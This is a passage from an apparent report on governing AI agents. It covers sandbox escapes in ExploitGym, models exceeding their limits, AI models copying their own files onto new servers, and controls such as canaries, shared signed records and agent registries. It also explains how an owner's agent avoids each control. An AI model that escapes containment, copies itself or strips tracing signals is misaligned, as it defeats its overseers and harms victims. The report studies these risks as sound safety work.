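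Someone could test this by rerunning the unsolvable ExploitGym tasks inside OpenShell, on an isolated network with the original flaws in the package server, and counting how many agents escape. Anthropic has simulated the Mythos 5 incident in a similar way to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But such simulations measure how often a model attempts harm, not how well a sandbox contains it.

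### How far the evidence reaches

The invoice agent would be much less likely to behave like this, because nobody would tell it to attack anything and it would run with the usual safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, Codex's normal harness and system prompt reduced the tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level.

The incidents also do not show how often agents exceed their limits. Anthropic's first search found six such runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The settings differed too much for a company to predict its own rate from either figure. There may also have been more incidents than were found, since some victims noticed nothing.

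Organisations rarely report when a sandbox works, but Anthropic has partly done so. In recent internal tests using its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. At least at Anthropic, wrong settings seem to be a more common problem than escapes.

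Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own failures. Anthropic changed its view between July and September, which is a reason to treat early explanations with caution. METR's investigation is the main outside check on the OpenAI case, but its staff spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It did not check OpenAI's report, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before it published these findings.

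OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also wanted their agents to stay within bounds, and all three stopped the tests once they understood what had happened. An owner who wants an agent to exceed its limits would have no reason to stop it.

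## What happens when an agent's owner does not want the controls?

Suppose a fraudster runs an agent that invents suppliers, emails forged invoices to companies and moves the stolen money. The fraudster will not put it in a sandbox or behind a payment gateway. Most of the controls described so far protect an owner from its agent, and the owner can switch them off. Only outsiders can enforce rules on the fraudster's agent. They include the services it contacts, its model provider, the cloud provider that rents out its server, the payment network and the maker of its chips.

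### Who else could refuse

A service that can recognise an agent can refuse it, whatever model the agent uses. US banks found recognising agents difficult in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that several large banks had begun to block or restrict outside agents in customers' accounts. The customer had usually given the agent a password. According to Mills's sources, many banks can't tell whether the customer directed what the agent did, and one executive said their bank struggled to distinguish an authorised agent from a rogue one. Most banks allow, or plan to allow, agents to read account information but not move money.

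The other outsiders have different information and different powers:

| Outsider | What it can see | What it can refuse | How an agent on private hardware escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Requests, the login and the network address | The login or the request | It poses as a person or uses a stolen login |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, its answers and the customer's account | Further answers | It runs a downloaded model, so the provider receives nothing |
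| Cloud provider | The customer, computing use and network traffic | The server | It doesn't rent a server |
| Payment network | Accounts, amounts and recipients | The payment | It uses other people's accounts or another way to pay |
| Chip maker | The buyer, and possibly the chip's use if the chip reports it | A sale, or a licence on chips that need one | It runs on chips already sold without such limits |

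A fraudster can avoid the model provider by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. If the fraudster also owns the computer, no cloud provider is involved either. The chip maker has little more control, because limits built into future chips would not affect older chips, and the owner may tamper with those limits.

The company that receives the invoice and the bank that receives the payment order can still refuse, wherever the model runs, because the fraudster needs them to get the money. Refusing does not stop an agent that can do harm without their help, for example by attacking somebody else's server.

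An agent that uses an open-weight model can still be within reach of controls, since many people run such models through hosting companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that even criminals often prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. It cites a case in which a single attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Criminals will rely less on hosted models as open-weight models improve. Agents may also spread to machines their owners never rented. Euronews (2026) reported a test in which AI models exploited vulnerabilities to copy model files onto new servers.

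### Tracing an agent through its model provider

A model provider can suspend the fraudster's account only if it knows which account to suspend. The invoice company has the forged email but doesn't know which model wrote it. The provider has the model's answers but doesn't know what the agent did with them. Chocron and colleagues propose to connect this information with a canary, a distinctive signal planted in something the agent will read:

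1. The company reports the emails to an authority that the provider recognises, such as the police.
2. The authority puts an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, into a reply to the fraudster's agent.
3. The agent sends the reply to its model, and the code enters the provider's logs.
4. The authority gives the provider the code and a short time window to search.
5. The provider finds the matching account and can warn its owner, slow the agent down or suspend it.

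A fraudster could use a separate program to rewrite incoming messages and remove such codes. The authority can then replace the code with something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. If the program removes that too, the agent can no longer respond properly.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the owner does not try to evade them, and good results with the second method when the owner does. The method is a prototype that requires providers to keep logs and cooperate, and it does not cover agents whose owners run the model themselves.

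### A simulated town with a shared record

When agents from several companies deal with one another, each company could check the actions of the others' agents against rules they have all accepted. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested this in a simulated town rebuilt from an earlier simulation, Emergence World. In the earlier simulation, ten agents running on xAI's Grok turned violent and all died within four days.

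The new town also has ten Grok agents. Each takes one turn per simulated hour and chooses from 39 tools for actions such as moving, working, talking and voting. Four of the tools let it commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

In some versions of the town, every action becomes a signed entry in a shared record. A fixed rule can refuse a crime before it takes effect, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues call prevention. Under deterrence, the crime goes ahead, but a victim or witness can report it and a proven report brings a penalty. The main comparison covered five runs of each version, each lasting three simulated days:

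| Version | Crimes committed |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 |
| Penalties, with proof from witnesses | 267 |
| Penalties, with proof from the signed record | 260 |
| Prevention | 0 |

The count of zero crimes is unsurprising, because prevention blocked the only four types of action that counted as crimes, refusing 37 attempts. In a separate set of runs, signing every action without enforcing any rule made no meaningful difference.

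This was not a fair test of penalties, because agents had to go to the police station to report a crime and rarely did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a two-day version in which agents could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and there were 118 crimes instead of 154. The record may not account for the whole difference, since the agents in that version had also been told that every reported crime would be proved.

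For invoices, the company, its suppliers and the bank could keep a similar record. The bank would pay only if the record held a purchase order signed by the company and a matching invoice signed by the supplier. Whatever computer the fraudster's agent ran on, it could not produce the supplier's signature without the supplier's key. But it could persuade an employee to add a false supplier. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot judge whether a permitted message is misleading.

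The experiments used one model, and the agents had no way to attack the record itself. All three researchers helped design the system they tested. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which reduces the risk of bias but does not replace an independent test.

### Why penalties may not deter an agent

The law can influence people who act for others because they usually have something to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how it does this through performance pay, fines, loss of a licence and damage to reputation. An AI agent does not necessarily value money, freedom or its reputation, so the threat of losing them may have no effect.

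A developer could try to build an agent that cares about things like money and freedom, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to put its interests above its principal's, and one that valued its freedom might resist a shutdown.

Kolt also argues that agents often cause harm through incompetence, which penalties do not fix. That argument has become weaker since 2025. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the model identified its target as a real company and continued anyway.

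The town offers some support for Kolt's main argument. In the two-day runs, an agent called Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict. After 49 of the 57 penalties, the punished agent committed another crime, typically about an hour later. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them.

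But the penalties were too small to show that deterrence fails. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost 210. With about a third of crimes reported, Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate the expected penalty as:

- with the signed record, 210 × 0.33 ≈ 69 points;
- with witnesses, who proved about 49% of reported intimidation, 210 × 0.33 × 0.49 ≈ 34 points.

Crime brought a net gain in points in both cases, so an agent that cared only about its points would also have continued. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidation to make it a net loss. The signed record seemed to affect the other nine agents more than it affected Anchor. They committed 11 crimes with the record and 28 with witnesses, while Anchor committed 107 and 126.

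Fines and lawsuits can still influence the people and companies that own agents. A company could sue a careless supplier whose agent sent it 500 duplicate invoices, for example. But it would first have to establish who owned the agent and whether that owner was legally responsible.

### Giving agents a legal identity

Current credentials can show that a server authorised an agent, but they don't settle who is liable if the agent exceeds its authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this the "legal attribution gap" and notes that Anthropic told prospective investors in November it was unclear whether an agent's actions could legally bind its user. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

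*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system that ties each agent to a responsible person or company. If a supplier's agent sent an invoice, the system would work roughly like this:

1. An independent registry holds a record of the agent, linked to the supplier. The public part of the record does not show names.
2. A "smart legal instrument", such as a contract that software can apply, sets out what the agent may do. It can also refer to the laws that apply.
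3. The agent presents proof of this authority when it contacts the invoice company.
4. Software run by the parties themselves checks each action against the instrument and blocks any that it forbids.
5. If the supplier withdraws the agent's authority, the registered status changes and later checks fail.

The fraudster would not register. The paper therefore recommends that organisations admit only registered agents to activities with legal consequences, and acknowledges that the benefits grow as more participants register. Organisations would still need to recognise an unregistered agent that poses as a person, which banks already struggle to do. The proposal is at most a prototype. Simulations were still running in November, and the remaining work includes a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks.

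In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for shared systems outside any one agent. They compare agents to drivers, who need traffic lights and speed cameras as well as training. Besides linking agents to their owners, they propose ways to certify an agent's properties, report incidents and reverse harmful actions.

One of their ideas would give owners a reason to cooperate. A service could open a separate channel for agents, with faster access and fewer limits than its ordinary website. If harmful instructions spread from agent to agent, the service could close that channel while people continued to use the website. The fraudster might still avoid the channel, but the service would have fewer legitimate agents on its website to confuse with the fraudster's.

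Chan and colleagues also note that no intermediary can monitor an agent that its owner runs locally. They suggest that people and other agents that deal with such an agent could report what it does. Such reports could warn other companies about a forged invoice, even if nobody knew who had sent it.

### Power over who may run an agent

Anyone who controls a registry, a leading model or a payment network could use that position to exclude competitors or critics. Gatekeepers may also have mixed motives for blocking agents. Albu reports that US banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Blocking agents may protect customers from fraud, but it also helps banks keep those deposits.

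*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AI companies should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs their agents, because nobody should be the judge in their own case. Giving the job to a government would still leave the power open to abuse, because a government that can revoke any agent's registration could silence an opposition party's agent as easily as it could stop a fraudster's.

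Local checking is a partial answer. In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and had one of them host the platform. When the host was honest, it prevented every crime. They then programmed it to exempt its own agents, delete their crimes from the log and file false reports against others. These are the totals for five runs of each version:

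| With a cheating organisation | It hosts the only log | Each organisation checks the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes by its agents | 71 | 0 |
| False reports accepted | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

The host also rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents. The other agents kept complaining and could have proposed expelling any of the cheating organisation's agents, but none did.

The result follows from the design, since an action needed approval from both of the other organisations and they were honest. If they had colluded, they could have blocked legitimate actions. Local checking makes it harder to falsify records or apply the rules selectively, but someone still has to set the rules and decide who may join. Open standards let a company change its software supplier without losing access, but they don't help a company that every registry rejects.

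### Surveillance and mistakes

Linking agents to their owners makes it easier to trace fraudsters, but also whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage new ideas, so they don't recommend identification for every use. Canaries create a similar risk, because a government could plant one on a banned website and ask the provider whose agents had read it.

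Chocron and colleagues would restrict searches to authorised requests with a legitimate basis and a narrow time window, and have the provider keep a record for auditors. These limits are sensible, but they depend on who grants the authorisation. The provider would also keep each request secret from the agent's owner. That makes sense during a fraud investigation, but an owner who never learns of a search can't challenge it.

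Shared records create a privacy problem of their own because every party keeps a copy of every entry. Suppliers would not want competitors to read their prices, so the company would probably need a separate record for each supplier.

Mistakes also become more serious when many services rely on the same decision. If a registry wrongly suspended an honest supplier's agent, every customer might reject the supplier's invoices on the same day. Certifiers can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy certifier TRUSTe, which often did not do the checks it claimed to do. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

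*Law at the Speed of AI* would leave the courts in place, so the supplier could go to court, and a signed record might help it prove its case. But the supplier might run out of money before the court decided. A registry should therefore give reasons for each suspension, lift it after a few days unless a person has confirmed it, and offer a quick appeal to someone independent. Customers should also keep accepting invoices from the supplier's human staff.

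### When countries' rules conflict

Countries may disagree about who is responsible for an agent. An Asian payments association, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reported in July that the Asia-Pacific region had no agreed standard on who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate.

Some differences between countries' rules are easy to handle. If one country limits an agent's payments to €5,000 and another to €10,000, software can apply the lower limit. But if one country requires the agent to disclose its owner's name and the other forbids it, no disclosure policy complies with both. Open standards would let each country's software read the other's rules, but governments would still have to resolve the conflict.

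The fraudster could also move to a country that requires no registration and run the agent there on private hardware. The invoice company and its bank would then have to protect themselves by refusing the payment.
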